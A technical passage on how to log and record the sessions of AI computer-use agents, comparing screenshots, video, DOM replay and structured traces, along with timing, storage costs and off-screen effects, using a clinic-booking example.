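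A shortcut's effect depends on the application and its state. Ctrl+C copies the selected text in most programs, but in a terminal it usually stops the running command. The recorder for the *A11y-CUA Dataset* makes the log easier to read by adding a probable intent, such as "copy" or "save", to the combinations it recognises. But "paste" doesn't identify the pasted text, so the driver also has to save the clipboard's contents or the field's new value.

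The effect of the same keystrokes can also depend on the operating system. Google's sample driver clears a field by pressing Meta+A and then Backspace. On a Mac, Meta is the Command key, so this selects all the text and deletes it. On Windows and Linux, where the usual shortcut is Ctrl+A, the same keys would normally select nothing, and Backspace would delete at most one character, leaving nearly all of the note about the egg allergy in the field.

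### The attributes of a readable event

For years, companies have logged how employees use software, mainly to find routine work to automate. *A Reference Data Model for Process-Related User Interaction Logs* (Abb and Rehse, 2022) proposed a common structure for these logs. *Process-related user interaction logs* (Abb and Rehse, 2024) extended the underlying review to 27 publications and ten commercial tools. Six attributes recur: the type of action, the target element, the element's place in the interface, the application, the input value and the time. The model adds the element's current state, the user and the task. The structure also suits agents because the user doesn't have to be human.

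Applied to the clinic's form, it gives records like these:

| Attribute | A click | Typed text | A shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action type | Left click | Text input | Ctrl+A |
| Target element | Button "Confirm" | Field "Notes" | Field "Notes" |
| Place in the interface | Form "Your appointment" | Form "Your appointment" | Form "Your appointment" |
| Application | Browser, with page address | Browser, with page address | Browser, with page address |
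| Input value | None | "prefers mornings" | None |
| State before the action | Enabled | Empty | Contains "allergic to eggs" |
| Time | 10:15:22 | 10:14:50 | 10:14:31 |
| User | Booking agent, for the patient | Booking agent, for the patient | Booking agent, for the patient |
| Task | Book a flu vaccination | Book a flu vaccination | Book a flu vaccination |

Readers of a log may need to know an element's place in the interface to understand what a click did. A sample log by Abb and Rehse contains the event "click confirm" twice, once to save a new entry in a form and once to confirm that the user wants to log out. Only the column for the surrounding panel or dialog distinguishes the two clicks. Yet seven of the ten commercial tools keep this information only as screenshots outside the log.

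A shortcut doesn't always target an element. "Undo" can apply to a whole application, and Ctrl+Alt+Delete to the whole system. In the model, the target can therefore be an element, a group of elements, an application or a system. If a recorder always named the focused element, a reader could wrongly conclude that the agent had undone a change in that field.

Almost every attribute in the model is optional, so a log can follow the model and still contain very little. The model has no standard attributes for coordinates, the method that identified the target, or the confidence of the match. It allows extra attributes, and an agent's log needs these because the other entries may depend on a hit test that was wrong.

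### When the page moves or the reference expires

A page can change between the screenshot and the click. For example, a banner that loads late may push the clinic's form down and put a link at (640, 60). One of OpenAI's sample drivers guards against this. It allows clicks only on a control called "Show pickup details" and checks that the requested point is within the control's bounds. Immediately before clicking, it looks up the bounds again and repeats the check. If the point is now outside them, the driver reports an error and doesn't click. The check wouldn't detect something lying on top of the control, and the page could still move in the instant after the check.

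The sample works because the developer knows in advance which control the agent should click. A general-purpose driver lacks that information, but it can run two hit tests, one on the page structure saved with the screenshot and one just before the click. Suppose the model's output named "Confirm" as the target. If the point was on "Confirm" in the screenshot but on the banner at the time of the click, the page probably moved. If the point was on "Back" in the screenshot, the model chose the wrong position. A scaling error can look like a moving page, which is another reason to log the final click point.

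Element references avoid some of this trouble, because the driver can reject one that has expired. Playwright then reports that the reference is "not found in the current page snapshot", so the log shows what went wrong. Coordinates don't expire, so an outdated click lands on whatever is now at that position.

Each reference is unique only within one snapshot, so the log also has to identify that snapshot. Playwright also accepts descriptions such as `getByRole('button', { name: 'Submit' })`. A reader can understand these without a snapshot, but still needs the page address and surrounding form if several buttons have the same name.

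### When there is no element to find

A log can't always name a useful element for a click. A drawing program on a web page may consist of a single canvas, so the hit test returns "canvas" wherever the agent clicks. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in the video editor CapCut, where the menus and export buttons have useful descriptions but the timeline and the handles for trimming clips need visual control. An icon without a label might appear in the log as "button, no name". Anthropic notes that some dropdown menus belong to the operating system and don't appear in the browser's viewport. A hit test in the page could then return the element behind the menu.

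A remote desktop is also only a picture to the computer that displays it. If the operator controls the remote machine, it is best to run the hit test there. *Work2Skill* does this for its Linux tasks. A Mac records the video and input, converts the pointer's position into the remote screen's pixels, and gets the element at that position from a collector running on the remote desktop. The two machines' clocks also have to agree, and the launcher rejects a difference of more than two seconds, which is a loose limit for matching individual clicks.

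Otherwise, the driver has to use weaker evidence:

| Source | What it contributes | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| DOM or accessibility tree | Role, name, state and bounds | Missing or wrong descriptions, canvases, remote desktops |
| Text recognition | Visible words and their position | Icons, low contrast, unusual fonts, overlapping windows; no evidence that a word is a button |
| Cropped image around the click | The target's appearance | Hard to search; needs a person or model to interpret it |
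| Model's explanation | The intended target | May differ from the element hit |

Tactile uses the accessibility tree first, then recognised text, then the image. It can also combine them, so if an unnamed button overlaps the recognised word "Confirm", the log entry can have the role from the tree and the name from the text. The entry should then list both sources, because the name is less certain than the role.

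A cropped image is worth adding even when text recognition works, because a reader can check the label against it. The driver should cut it from the full-size screenshot, where small icons keep their detail, and mark the point of the click. The crop should include enough of the surroundings to show which form or dialog the button belongs to.

Published accuracy figures for such labels are scarce. The closest evidence in the work on Tactile is a comparison of task success rates. Liu and colleagues tested the coding agent Codex on Mac tasks with a limit of 100 steps. With Tactile, its success rate rose from 45.2% to 55.3% on tasks where the important controls had useful accessibility data, and from 27.8% to 33.3% where the data was missing or unreliable. Good descriptions of controls seem to help agents act, but these figures don't measure how often a log names the right element.

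Operators can measure how often a hit test identifies the right element. When an agent clicks by element reference, the driver already has a reference to the target, so a developer can run the hit test at the position of each such click and count how often it returns the same element. This rate would probably overstate the accuracy for clicks by coordinate, since agents often use coordinates where the accessibility tree is poor. For those clicks, someone has to compare a sample of the labels with the screenshots by hand.

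## Ways to record a whole session

A log of single actions leaves out whatever happens between them. If a clinic's page briefly shows "We can hold this appointment for two minutes" while the model is choosing its next action, the log won't include that message. Many operators therefore record the whole session, using a screenshot per step, continuous video, a DOM recording, or a structured trace that links each action to a copy of the page.

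### A screenshot per step

The simplest format is a series of images, one for each action. BrowserOS, which records what AI agents do in a browser on the user's own computer, saves a JPEG for most steps and shows it next to the action's arguments and result. A reader can skim the images from a long run to find where it went wrong.

Each screenshot shows only an instant, so the record would include the message about the two-minute hold only if the driver happened to take a screenshot while the message was visible. If the driver takes screenshots only after actions, the image from one step also serves as the "before" image for the next, although the page may have changed while the model was choosing. Taking a second screenshot immediately before each action mostly solves this problem. A screenshot of the viewport still omits every other tab and any text further down the page.

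### Continuous video

Video covers the time between steps. What it shows depends on whether the recorder captures the browser's output or the whole display.

Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents in the cloud, records sessions with Chrome's screencast function. This captures an image of the viewport whenever the page changes, so a still page produces no frames. The recorder timestamps each frame and sends it off as a PNG image. Other machines encode each ten-second stretch as video, so that encoding doesn't take processor time from the agent's browser.

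Kernel, another provider of cloud browsers, records the whole display with the program ffmpeg. Kernel's *Introducing Browser Session Replays for Web Agents* reports that running the browser, a live view and the recorder together at 1080p slowed the browser and dropped frames. Kernel therefore fixed the resolution and capped the frame rate. A recorder that slows the browser may also change what the agent does, because the agent's next screenshot may show a page that is still loading.

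Capturing the display also records what the operating system draws. The provider Steel used Chrome's screencast for live viewing until it found that native alerts, dropdown menus and permission dialogs were missing, as Hussien explains in *Headful Sessions*. If "Confirm" opened a native dialog, a screencast might show an unchanged page and an agent clicking on nothing. Browserbase's recordings may miss the same elements, since they use the same Chrome function.

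But a display shows only the tab in front. Upstash, which also offers browsers for agents, records the foreground tab and marks each switch to another tab. Browserbase makes a separate video of each tab, for up to ten tabs at once, so a viewer can check what happened in the background.

Like a screenshot, a video doesn't contain the names or states of elements. It may also cover only part of the session. Kernel, for example, lets developers stop and restart the recording, and suggests leaving it off during sensitive actions. Operators should log when the recording stops and restarts so that nobody mistakes a gap for inactivity.

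### DOM recording with rrweb

A DOM recording contains a description of the page instead of pictures of it. rrweb, an open-source library, is the usual tool. It runs as a script inside the page and works like this:

1. The recorder makes a full snapshot of the DOM. It gives every node (an element or a piece of text) a number, stores the current values of form fields, copies in the stylesheets where it can, and disables the page's scripts in the copy.
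2. The browser then notifies the recorder of each change to the DOM. The recorder stores the change with its time, along with clicks, scrolling and typing.
3. A player builds a new page from the snapshot and applies the changes to it at the recorded intervals.

In simplified form, a recording of the clinic booking might contain these lines:

```
10:15:18.204  full snapshot  412 nodes; node 31 is button "Confirm"
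10:15:22.310  click          node 31
10:15:22.874  remove         node 12, form "Your appointment"
10:15:22.874  add            node 413, text "Appointment booked"
```

The click's target comes from the browser's own event, so the driver doesn't need a separate hit test. If a script changes the page directly, the recording contains the change without a click before it.

Browsers' ordinary timers can fire late, which would make a replay drift. *How does session replay work Part3*, by yz-yu, a maintainer of the library, describes a timer that continually corrects itself and in most cases keeps the delay within one frame. When a viewer jumps to a later moment, the player applies all the earlier changes at once and continues from there.

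Because the changes build on one another, one missing change can make the rest of the replay wrong. Periodic full snapshots limit how much of the replay is affected. They also let a developer keep only the end of a session, though not an exact number of events. In an example from rrweb's guide, the recorder takes a snapshot every 200 events, and the developer keeps the last 200 to 400 events.

### Where the reconstruction departs from the screen

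The player shows a new page that may lack parts of the original or display them differently, so the project's description of its replay as "pixel perfect" is too strong for the websites agents visit.

For example, the DOM contains a canvas element but not the drawing on it, so with default settings the replay shows an empty area. rrweb can store images of the canvas, but replaying them requires allowing scripts to run in the player. rrweb labels this option unsafe because a recorded page may contain hostile code.

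Frames embedded from other websites are often missing too. The clinic might take payment through such a frame, and a dispute could depend on what it showed. The library can record these frames only if its script also runs inside them. According to PostHog's *Iframe recording*, a site owner can't add the script to a frame that belongs to someone else. An agent's operator controls the browser and may be able to load the script into every frame, but Cloudflare's *Session recording* lists frames from other origins as missing from its recordings.

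A replay can differ from the original session because styles and images may have changed since. By default, the recorder stores an image's address and the player fetches the image again, so the replay may show a newer picture or none. The recorder doesn't collect fonts by default either, and a substitute font can move a button away from the recorded click position. Browserbase found that replays could show current data, such as today's weather, instead of what was on screen during the session. Newly fetched images are a more likely cause than running code, since the player disables the page's scripts.

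Some menus open when the pointer rests on them. A script can't trigger the browser's hover state, so the player imitates it with extra style rules. Because BrowserOS's recorder doesn't store cursor movements, some of these menus may stay closed in its replays.

If a session uses several tabs, the recorder has to run in each one. Cloudflare stores a separate stream of events for each tab, while Browserbase's older DOM interface returned data for only the main tab. According to Browserbase's *Session recording (rrweb)*, some websites, including OpenTable, may block DOM replay.

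Some gaps in a recording are deliberate. Cloudflare masks the contents of all input fields by default, so a replay wouldn't show that the agent typed "prefers mornings" in the notes field.

Viewers can see that something is missing when a replay has an empty area. Outdated images and missed changes are more misleading because the page can still look plausible. Browserbase reports that its DOM replays often looked correct when they were wrong.

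### Structured traces

A structured trace is organised by action. For each action, it stores the command, copies of the page or screen, and often timing and errors.

Playwright's *Trace viewer* describes up to three DOM snapshots per action, taken when the program calls the action, at the moment of the input, and afterwards. The middle snapshot highlights the element and the exact click position. A reader can compare it with the first to check whether the page moved before the click. The trace also includes console messages, network requests and a strip of screenshots. The viewer can show only the requests made during an action, but the action didn't necessarily cause them all.

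Playwright was built for software testing, and its usual advice for tests is to record a trace only when rerunning one that failed. This doesn't suit a booking agent, because a second attempt might book a second appointment. For agents, Playwright's *Tracing* has an option that saves a trace of every session.

Cua, which provides computers and software for agents, has a *Tracing API* that records sessions on whole desktops. It stores each call to the computer with its arguments, result, error and time, and takes a screenshot after clicks, typing and key presses. Its sample entry for a click contains the coordinate (100, 200), the result `null` and the value `success: true`, but doesn't identify the clicked element. Accessibility trees would help, but they are off by default.

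Neither trace includes the model's reasoning. Cua keeps that in a separate record called a trajectory, with one screenshot per agent turn. If an agent performs three actions in a turn, the trajectory has the reasoning and the trace has a screenshot after each action, so a developer may well want both.

A trace can also combine a DOM snapshot with video. WebdriverIO, a browser-testing tool, has a player that switches between the reconstructed page and the recorded video for the same action. A reader can check the reconstruction against the video and use the DOM for details the video doesn't show.

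### What providers chose

Cloudflare records the DOM because the result is lightweight and easy to inspect. Amazon's AgentCore also records DOM changes, along with user actions, console messages and network events, and stores them in compressed text files, according to AWS's *Session Recording and Replay*. AgentCore reconstructs the session from these files in a panel called "Video Player", so a viewer could mistake the replay for video footage.

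OpenHands, an open-source agent system, also uses rrweb, but its *Browser Session Recording* has the agent start and stop the recording through its own tools. This is convenient for debugging, but for an audit the driver should control the recorder, because an agent that fails to start it or stops it too early leaves some or all of its actions unrecorded.

Kernel chose video because it considers DOM reconstruction "lossy" and likely to miss transitions and changing states. Steel replaced rrweb with video after replays differed from what the agent had seen. Browserbase switched to video in January 2026, according to its *Session Recordings* (2026). It is now retiring its DOM replay interface, and its current replay interface supplies only video. In September, StackOne's *Browserbase connector* (2026), which links other software to Browserbase, switched from the old recording call to the new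 one.

These companies were promoting new products, and none published how often DOM replays had failed. But Browserbase and Steel had both offered DOM replays to customers and dropped them for much the same reason, which is fairly good evidence that DOM recording is unreliable as the only record of an agent that can visit any website. It is more dependable on a site the operator controls, where a developer can test the replay and add the recorder to embedded frames.

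An operator can use more than one recording method. Hyperbrowser, for example, records the DOM by default and can also record video. It warns that session recordings don't include server logs or database changes.

### Edited recordings

Some recordings are edited before anyone sees them. Warp, whose coding agents can test software on a remote desktop, makes videos for the people who review the agents' work. According to Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings*, its software cuts out the time when the agent is planning, idle or waiting for the network, then adds ripples at clicks, trails along drags and labels for keyboard shortcuts. It labels typed text only as "typing…" to avoid exposing sensitive input.

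This makes a good demonstration, but the cuts can remove evidence. If the clinic's page took 40 seconds to respond and the agent pressed "Confirm" again, the edited video might show two clicks in quick succession. The message about the two-minute hold could be cut because it appeared while the model was planning. Warp bases its cuts on successful interactions, so a failed one might also be missing. The markers are drawn into the video and can cover a small control.

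Warp also discards the recording if someone cancels a running conversation. People may cancel because the agent is doing something wrong, and those recordings would be the most useful to keep.

Other tools alter the picture during recording. Playwright's *Video Recording* describes callouts that appear on the page and full-screen title cards whose text the agent can write. A card reading "Appointment confirmed" would be the agent's own statement, so viewers shouldn't mistake it for text from a clinic's website.

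An operator who shortens a recording should keep the unedited original and a list of the cuts that maps times in the short version to times in the full one. The player can draw click markers from separate data, so viewers can turn them off. Skipping idle time doesn't require cuts. The rrweb player has an option to skip inactive periods without changing the stored events.

### Putting everything on one clock

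A reader has to match the model call, the action and the video frame to find out what was on screen when the model requested a click. Laminar's *Session replay for browser agents* describes a service that matches them by synchronising the browser recording with timed records of model calls, tool calls and browser steps. Developers using it with Browser Use, an agent framework, can watch the session alongside the current step and the tool's input and output.

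The times often start from different points. Browserbase's old DOM interface gave milliseconds since 1970, the standard way for computers to store a date and time. The new one measures from the start of the session. In an example from Browserbase's *Introducing the Session Replay API*, the recording of a second tab begins 13.001 seconds into the session. For an action at time $t$, in a session that started at $T_0$, the position in a recording that began $o$ seconds later is

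$$p = (t - T_0) - o$$

In BrowserOS, each tab's recording has its own starting point. If the session started at 10:14:00.000 and the second tab's recording started 13.001 seconds later, a click at 10:15:22.310 is 82.310 seconds into the session but 69.309 seconds into that recording. A reader who overlooked the offset would look 13 seconds too late.

Video encoding can introduce timing errors. Browserbase's encoder treats every ten-second segment as if it began at zero, so the company overwrites the timing in each file. Without this correction, the frame at 82.310 seconds would be labeled 2.310 seconds.

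The driver and the browser may also run on machines whose clocks differ. Suppose the driver requests the browser's time at 10:14:00.000 by its own clock and receives the answer, 10:14:02.140, at 10:14:00.080. The browser probably read its clock about halfway through the exchange, so the browser's clock is ahead by about 2.100 seconds, with an error of at most 0.040 seconds. The driver can store this offset and measure it again during long sessions. The clock inside a page isn't fully reliable either, because some older code libraries redefine the function that returns the time. The current version of rrweb guards against this.

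Matching entries by a shared identifier is safer than matching them by time alone, because a clock may be wrong. The driver can add the call's identifier to a DOM recording as a custom event, or to a Cua trace as metadata. Storing both absolute and relative times helps to reveal clock errors. In Cua's sample trace, which is only an illustration, the click is timestamped January 2024 although the trace starts in January 2025.

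Even when the clocks match, a recording can miss what happens between frames. Steel measured Chrome's screencast at 4 to 12 frames per second. At 4 frames per second, two scripted clicks within a quarter of a second may have only one frame between them.

### Which format answers which question

The table compares the formats when an operator uses each one alone.

| Question | Screenshot per step | Video | DOM recording | Structured trace |
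|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was visible after an action? | Yes | Yes | Usually, as a reconstruction | Yes, if it includes images |
| What appeared between actions? | No | Yes | Yes, if the DOM changed | Only if it includes video or frequent images |
| Which element did a click hit? | Only by inference | Only by inference | Yes, if the recorder ran in that frame | Yes, if it stores the element |
| What text was outside the viewport? | No | No | Yes, if it was in the DOM | Yes, with DOM snapshots |
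| What did a canvas show? | Yes | Yes | Not by default | Yes, if it includes images |
| Did a native dialog open? | Yes, if the image covers the display | Yes, if the video covers the display | No | Yes, if its images cover the display |
| What happened in a background tab? | No | Yes, with a video per tab | Yes, if the recorder ran there | Usually only if the agent acted there |
| What did the driver do, and what was the result? | No | Only the visible part | Only events and changes in the page | Yes |
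| Why did the model choose the action? | No | No | No | Only with the model's output added |
| Did the clinic save the appointment? | No | No | No | Perhaps, if it includes the server's replies |

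## Storage volume and capture frequency

Any of these formats can produce more data than an operator wants to keep. An operator can estimate the volume before recording anything:

$$V_{screenshots} = \text{steps} \times \text{frames per step} \times \text{average frame size}$$

$$V_{video} = \frac{\text{bitrate} \times \text{duration}}{8}$$

A long session of 200 steps, with a 300 KB screenshot before and after each action, produces 200 × 2 × 300 KB = 120 MB of screenshots. If the session lasts 30 minutes, video at 500 kbit/s takes up 500 × 1,800 / 8 = 112,500 KB, or about 113 MB, where dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes.

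At 10,000 such sessions a month, screenshots add 1.2 TB a month and video about 1.1 TB. The total on disk depends on how long the operator keeps the recordings. Screenshots level off at 14.4 TB if kept for a year, and at about 280 GB if kept for seven days.

The two formats need similar amounts of storage in the example only because of the assumed nine seconds per step. Screenshot storage grows with the number of steps and video storage grows with time, so a slower model makes video larger relative to screenshots. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, ran agents on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks. With the larger of their two models, a task took 666 seconds on average, and their figures imply about 29 steps, or 23 seconds per step. At that pace, 200 steps would take 77 minutes and produce about 290 MB of video, while the screenshots would still total 120 MB. The 29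 steps also suggest that 200 is a high assumption for everyday tasks.

### Measured sizes

Published figures can replace some of these assumptions. screenpipe, an open-source program that records a user's screen, reports the size of its JPEG images. Broadcom's *Sizing recommendations for PAM session recording storage file system* gives lab results for video of remote sessions, and PrivX's *Session Recording and Playback* gives a rule of thumb for similar recordings. Microsoft estimates the size of text logs for its desktop automation software. The last column shows each figure applied to the example session.

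| Measurement | Reported size | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| screenpipe, 1080p JPEG | About 80 KB per image | 32 MB for 400 images |
| Broadcom, black screen at 1080p | 71 KB in 3 minutes | 0.7 MB for 30 minutes |
| Broadcom, reading text at 1080p | 3.6 MB in 3 minutes | 36 MB |
| Broadcom, scrolling through photographs at 1080p | 224 MB in 3 minutes | 2.2 GB |
| PrivX, remote administration | About 100 MB per hour | 50 MB |
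| Microsoft, text log | About 3 KB per action | 0.6 MB for 200 actions |

Reading text needs about 160 kbit/s and scrolling through photographs about 10 Mbit/s, so the assumed 500 kbit/s is too high for the clinic's form and much too low for an agent comparing holiday flats. If only 1% of the 10,000 sessions consisted of scrolling through photographs and the rest of reading text, that 1% would still take up almost two fifths of the space. Akeyless' *Storage and Recording Capacity* advises operators to measure three to five representative sessions of each type, which is a sensible start but could easily miss sessions that make up only 1% of the total.

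Network logs can be larger than screenshots. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) measured recordings of visits to 8,934 websites. The HAR file, which lists the browser's network requests and responses, averaged 8.2 MB, while screenshots averaged 0.4 MB. At that average, a session that opened 15 sites would produce about 123 MB of network data.

Text records of the agent's own work are much smaller than screenshots. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, November 2026) estimates the storage for 1,000 "transfers", meaning movements of information such as an observation reaching the model or an action reaching the screen. Text records with pointers to the full content take about half a megabyte, while archived screenshots take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes. The text figure is based on measured records, which averaged 524 bytes, but the screenshot figure is a rough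 estimate. It is consistent with a screenshot size of 300 KB, at which 1,000 images take 300 MB.

An operator therefore saves almost no storage by trimming the text. Deleting the images saves a lot, but the operator can't recover them from their pointers. If a pointer includes a hash (a fingerprint computed from the file), the operator can use it only to check that a surviving copy is genuine. The driver can't retake a screenshot once the screen has changed.

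### What sparse capture misses

Another way to save space is to capture less often. If a recorder takes one frame every $T$ seconds, it catches an event that lasts $d$ seconds with probability

$$P = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

The table applies this to a message that stays on screen for two seconds, in a 30-minute session with 300 KB frames.

| Interval | Chance of catching the message | Frames | Volume |
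|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 100% | 1,800 | 540 MB |
| 2 seconds | 100% | 900 | 270 MB |
| 5 seconds | 40% | 360 | 108 MB |
| 10 seconds | 20% | 180 | 54 MB |
| 30 seconds | 7% | 60 | 18 MB |

Five seconds is a realistic capture interval. *StreamEmbed* (2026), which tests search in screen histories, sampled an agent's screen every five seconds, and one intended use of the history was for people to check it later. On average, such a history would omit three out of five messages shown for two seconds.

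The formula assumes that the message appears at a random moment relative to the captures. This is false for screenshots tied to actions, because messages tend to follow actions too. If the driver takes its screenshot half a second after a click, and the clinic's server always takes one second to produce a warning that stays up for two seconds, the screenshot will always miss the warning. Waiting longer doesn't reliably help. *Feedback-Driven Automated Whole Bug Report Reproduction for Android Apps* (2024) describes testing tools that wait about five seconds for a stable screen and therefore often miss messages that disappear quickly, including error messages.

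Agents also miss short-lived messages. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten tasks that depended on them. The model solved four tasks with one screenshot per step and eight with extra frames captured once per second. But the setup with extra frames also used a better-structured prompt, which accounted for most of the improvement across the whole benchmark, so the result is only weak evidence that more frequent capture helps.

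### Choosing when to capture

Capturing the screen at fixed intervals is simple and doesn't depend on the agent, but it produces many near-identical images while the model generates its next action. Capturing it at each action records the moments a reader is most likely to need.

One image per action is often too few, because the screen can change between the agent's observation and its action. Su and colleagues cite an average gap of 6.51 seconds between the two on OSWorld. In their own runs with the larger model, the screen had changed enough to invalidate the planned action in 17.4% of steps. In those steps, a driver that saves only the image sent to the model would have no picture of the screen the click landed on.

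A recorder can also compare successive frames and save one when enough pixels have changed. Li and Shi checked the screen about three times a second and skipped a frame if fewer than 1% of its pixels differed from the last one saved. Across 50 tasks on static pages, this added only seven images. Events shorter than about 300 milliseconds could still fall between two checks.

It is hard to choose a threshold that catches small but important changes and ignores irrelevant ones. According to *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), an idle Ubuntu desktop changes by less than 0.05% of its pixels per second, while a small notification banner changes 1.1%. A 1% threshold would barely catch the banner. It would miss the clinic's page replacing "9:00" with "11:00" in an area of 40 by 16 pixels, which would change at most 0.07% of a 1280 by 720 viewport. On a slightly busier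 desktop, clocks and blinking cursors would also trigger a threshold low enough to catch that edit. For small text changes, a change in the DOM or accessibility tree is a better trigger than a change in pixels.

framewatch, a recorder for coding agents, saves an image when a window settles after a burst of changes, or when a busy indicator starts or stops. Its documentation has an example in which a test run shrinks from about 75 screenshots to two images and four timeline entries. But a warning that appeared and vanished during the burst might not be in either image. Su and colleagues also point out that a still screen isn't necessarily a finished one, since a page can pause while it loads. A recorder can recover from this by taking another image when the page changes again.

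Many recorders combine triggers. screenpipe captures a frame after clicks, pauses in typing, scrolling, copying, and changes of window or application, and every five seconds when nothing happens. According to its documentation, eight hours of recording this way produces about 3,840 frames and takes 300 MB, compared with 28,800 frames and 0.8 to 1.6 GB at one frame per second. Storage falls by a smaller proportion than the number of frames, possibly because older versions packed frames into compressed video and newer ones store separate JPEGs.

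Gaps in such a record need an explanation, as they do in paused video. *Activity Frames* (Iyamu, 2026) analysed months of one person's screen captures, taken by a recorder that fell back to a capture after 30 seconds without one. The median gap between captures was 6.1 seconds, but one in ten was longer than about 30 seconds. Iyamu's format lists periods without capture, which readers must treat as unknown. An agent's recorder can show that it was still running, even when it saves no images, by writing a line of text at regular intervals, which takes little storage.

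Risky steps can also trigger capture, but the most useful moments may be over by the time capture starts. A recorder can still save them by keeping the last minute of video in memory and storing it only when a trigger fires. At 500 kbit/s, that minute takes 3.75 MB. Microsoft's *View unattended run video logs in portal* describes a feature, in preview since September 2026, that provides video of the last moments before an unattended run fails.

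Failure is a poor choice as the only trigger for recording, because an agent that books the wrong appointment may finish without an error, and the recorder would then save nothing. Approval requests, payments, deletions and clicks on buttons such as "Confirm" are better triggers, although a driver can recognise the button only if its hit test works.

### Ways to cut the volume

Deduplicating screenshots by hash loses the least information. An open-source tool described in Bernstein's *Browser / computer-use adapter (computer_use)* hashes the screenshot before each action and stores identical images only once. Each step still has its own entry, so a reader can see which steps had the same screen. However, a single changed pixel produces a different hash, so a clock in the corner of the screen can cause the tool to store otherwise identical screenshots separately.

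Deduplication also reduces the storage that frequent sampling needs. For *MemU-Bench* (2026), a test set built from phone use, a script took a screenshot every 0.3 seconds, and the researchers later removed consecutive identical images. Looser matching saves more space but can remove evidence. *PopSweeper* (2024), a tool that closes pop-ups during app tests, skips an image if its colour distribution is similar to that of the previous image. This is reasonable for finding pop-ups, but it could miss a change from "9:00" to "11:00" because the colours stay almost the same.

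Most video formats save space by storing occasional full frames and only the changes between them, much as a DOM recording does with snapshots. Here too, more frequent full frames limit the effect of a damaged or missing change, but Broadcom notes that they also make the file larger.

Lossy compression is less useful for screenshots than for photographs. JPEG leaves faint ripples around sharp edges, including those of letters, while PNG preserves every pixel. In an example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a simple graphic with text took 1,920 bytes as a PNG and 3,594 as a JPEG. For a photograph, the PNG was 7.7 times as large as the JPEG. Operators can compare the two formats on pages their agent visits. A recompressed copy has a different hash from the image the model received, so the driver should record the original's hash first.

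Lower resolution makes small text and checkboxes harder to read, and may save less storage than the drop in pixels suggests. In Broadcom's tests, video of someone reading text took 2.58 MB at 800 by 600 and 3.6 MB at 1920 by 1080. The smaller screen had 77% fewer pixels, but the file was only 28% smaller. The figures come from separate sessions, so the comparison is rough.

The largest savings come from keeping full detail only around consequential actions. If 10 of the 200 steps are consequential, the driver can keep two 300 KB images for each of them and one 80 KB JPEG for each of the others. The total is 6 MB + 15.2 MB = 21.2 MB, or 82% less than before. Shah and Kathrotia also suggest storing cropped regions, which would save more space but could omit a warning elsewhere on the page.

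Nobody knows in advance which steps will matter. The agent may have selected the wrong clinic 40 steps before it pressed "Confirm". Tiered retention reduces the risk of discarding a step that matters, because the operator keeps everything at first and thins it out later. With 10,000 sessions a month, keeping full detail for seven days and the reduced version until day 90 would take about 870 GB, compared with 3.6 TB for 90 days of full detail. The operator also needs to be able to stop the thinning for a session as soon as someone complains about it. Data protection law may limit how long the operator can keep any tier.

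### Settings in existing products

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building agents. Its computer-use feature became generally available in May 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). By default, it stores detailed logs in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database. Microsoft lists their contents, which include:

- the instruction and inputs
- each action's type, coordinates and time, with a screenshot
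- the websites and applications the agent used
- the credentials it used, and the machine and user account it ran on
- the number of times it escalated to a human

The list doesn't mention the name of the clicked element, so a reader may have to find it in the screenshot.

Administrators can choose from three levels of detail. "All data" is the default, "Data without screenshots" omits the images, and "Minimal" currently does the same as "Data without screenshots". The agent's ordinary transcripts contain screenshots at every level, so an administrator who chooses "Data without screenshots" to protect personal data will still be storing screenshots.

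The detailed logs are kept for seven days by default, but administrators can extend this to almost 64 years or keep the logs forever. Seven days is short for the clinic booking, because a patient whose appointment is ten days away might discover the mistake on arrival, three days after the detailed log was deleted.

Other tools limit the size of each recording. Bernstein has a default cap of 64 MiB per run and returns an error when a run exceeds it. With one 300 KB screenshot before each action and no duplicates, the cap allows 223 actions. With two screenshots per action, the example session would exceed the cap at step 112. An explicit error is better than silently dropping images, but the operator still has to decide whether the agent should stop partway through a task or continue without a record.

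Warp ends a recording after 10 minutes or 1 GiB, whichever comes first. A recording of an ordinary form would reach the time limit well before the size limit, and the average OSWorld task in Su and colleagues' tests would exceed the time limit. This kind of limit tends to cut off the most important click, since "Confirm" usually comes near the end of a booking. Starting a new file at the limit would avoid this, as would overwriting the oldest footage if space is short.

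## Effects that never appear on screen

An off-screen effect is a change that an action causes but the captured screen doesn't show. For example, after an agent presses "Confirm", the clinic's server may send an email, or the page may submit the form twice and display a single confirmation. No screenshot or video would show the email or the second submission. Whether other effects are off-screen depends on the type of capture. A new tab is usually visible in an image of the whole desktop but not in a screenshot of the viewport.

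| Effect | In the booking | Where to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| New tab | A privacy notice opens behind the form | Browser events |
| Download | The browser saves a PDF of the confirmation | Browser events, operating system |
| Cookie or permission change | The agent lets the site send notifications | Browser storage and settings |
| Background request | The page sends the patient's postcode to a map service | Network capture |
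| Autosaved draft | The clinic stores the notes field before anyone submits the form | Network capture, clinic's database |
| Repeated submission | One click sends the form twice | Network capture, clinic's database |
| Email from the server | The clinic writes to the patient's doctor | Clinic's mail log |
| Record in someone else's system | The clinic's server updates a national vaccination register | The register's audit log |

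The operator controls the browser and can record the first few effects directly. The last two happen between other organisations' computers, and the operator may never learn of them.

### Browser events

A browser can notify the driver when a tab opens or a download starts. In Anthropic's browser toolset, the driver reports these events in a structured block, which lists all open tabs and has a field called `state_changes` for side effects. Each download has its own identifier because it may finish during a later action:

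```
left_click    download_started    dl-1
screenshot    download_completed  dl-1  48213 bytes
```

Without the identifier, a reader might think that taking the screenshot had produced the file.

The field covers only new tabs and downloads. It omits changed cookies, granted permissions, submitted forms, and tabs that open and close during the same action, as a sign-in window might. The driver can detect many of these changes by comparing the browser's cookies and permissions before and after an action. The comparison also catches cookies that a page script set without a network request.

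### What the model reads and what the recorder stores

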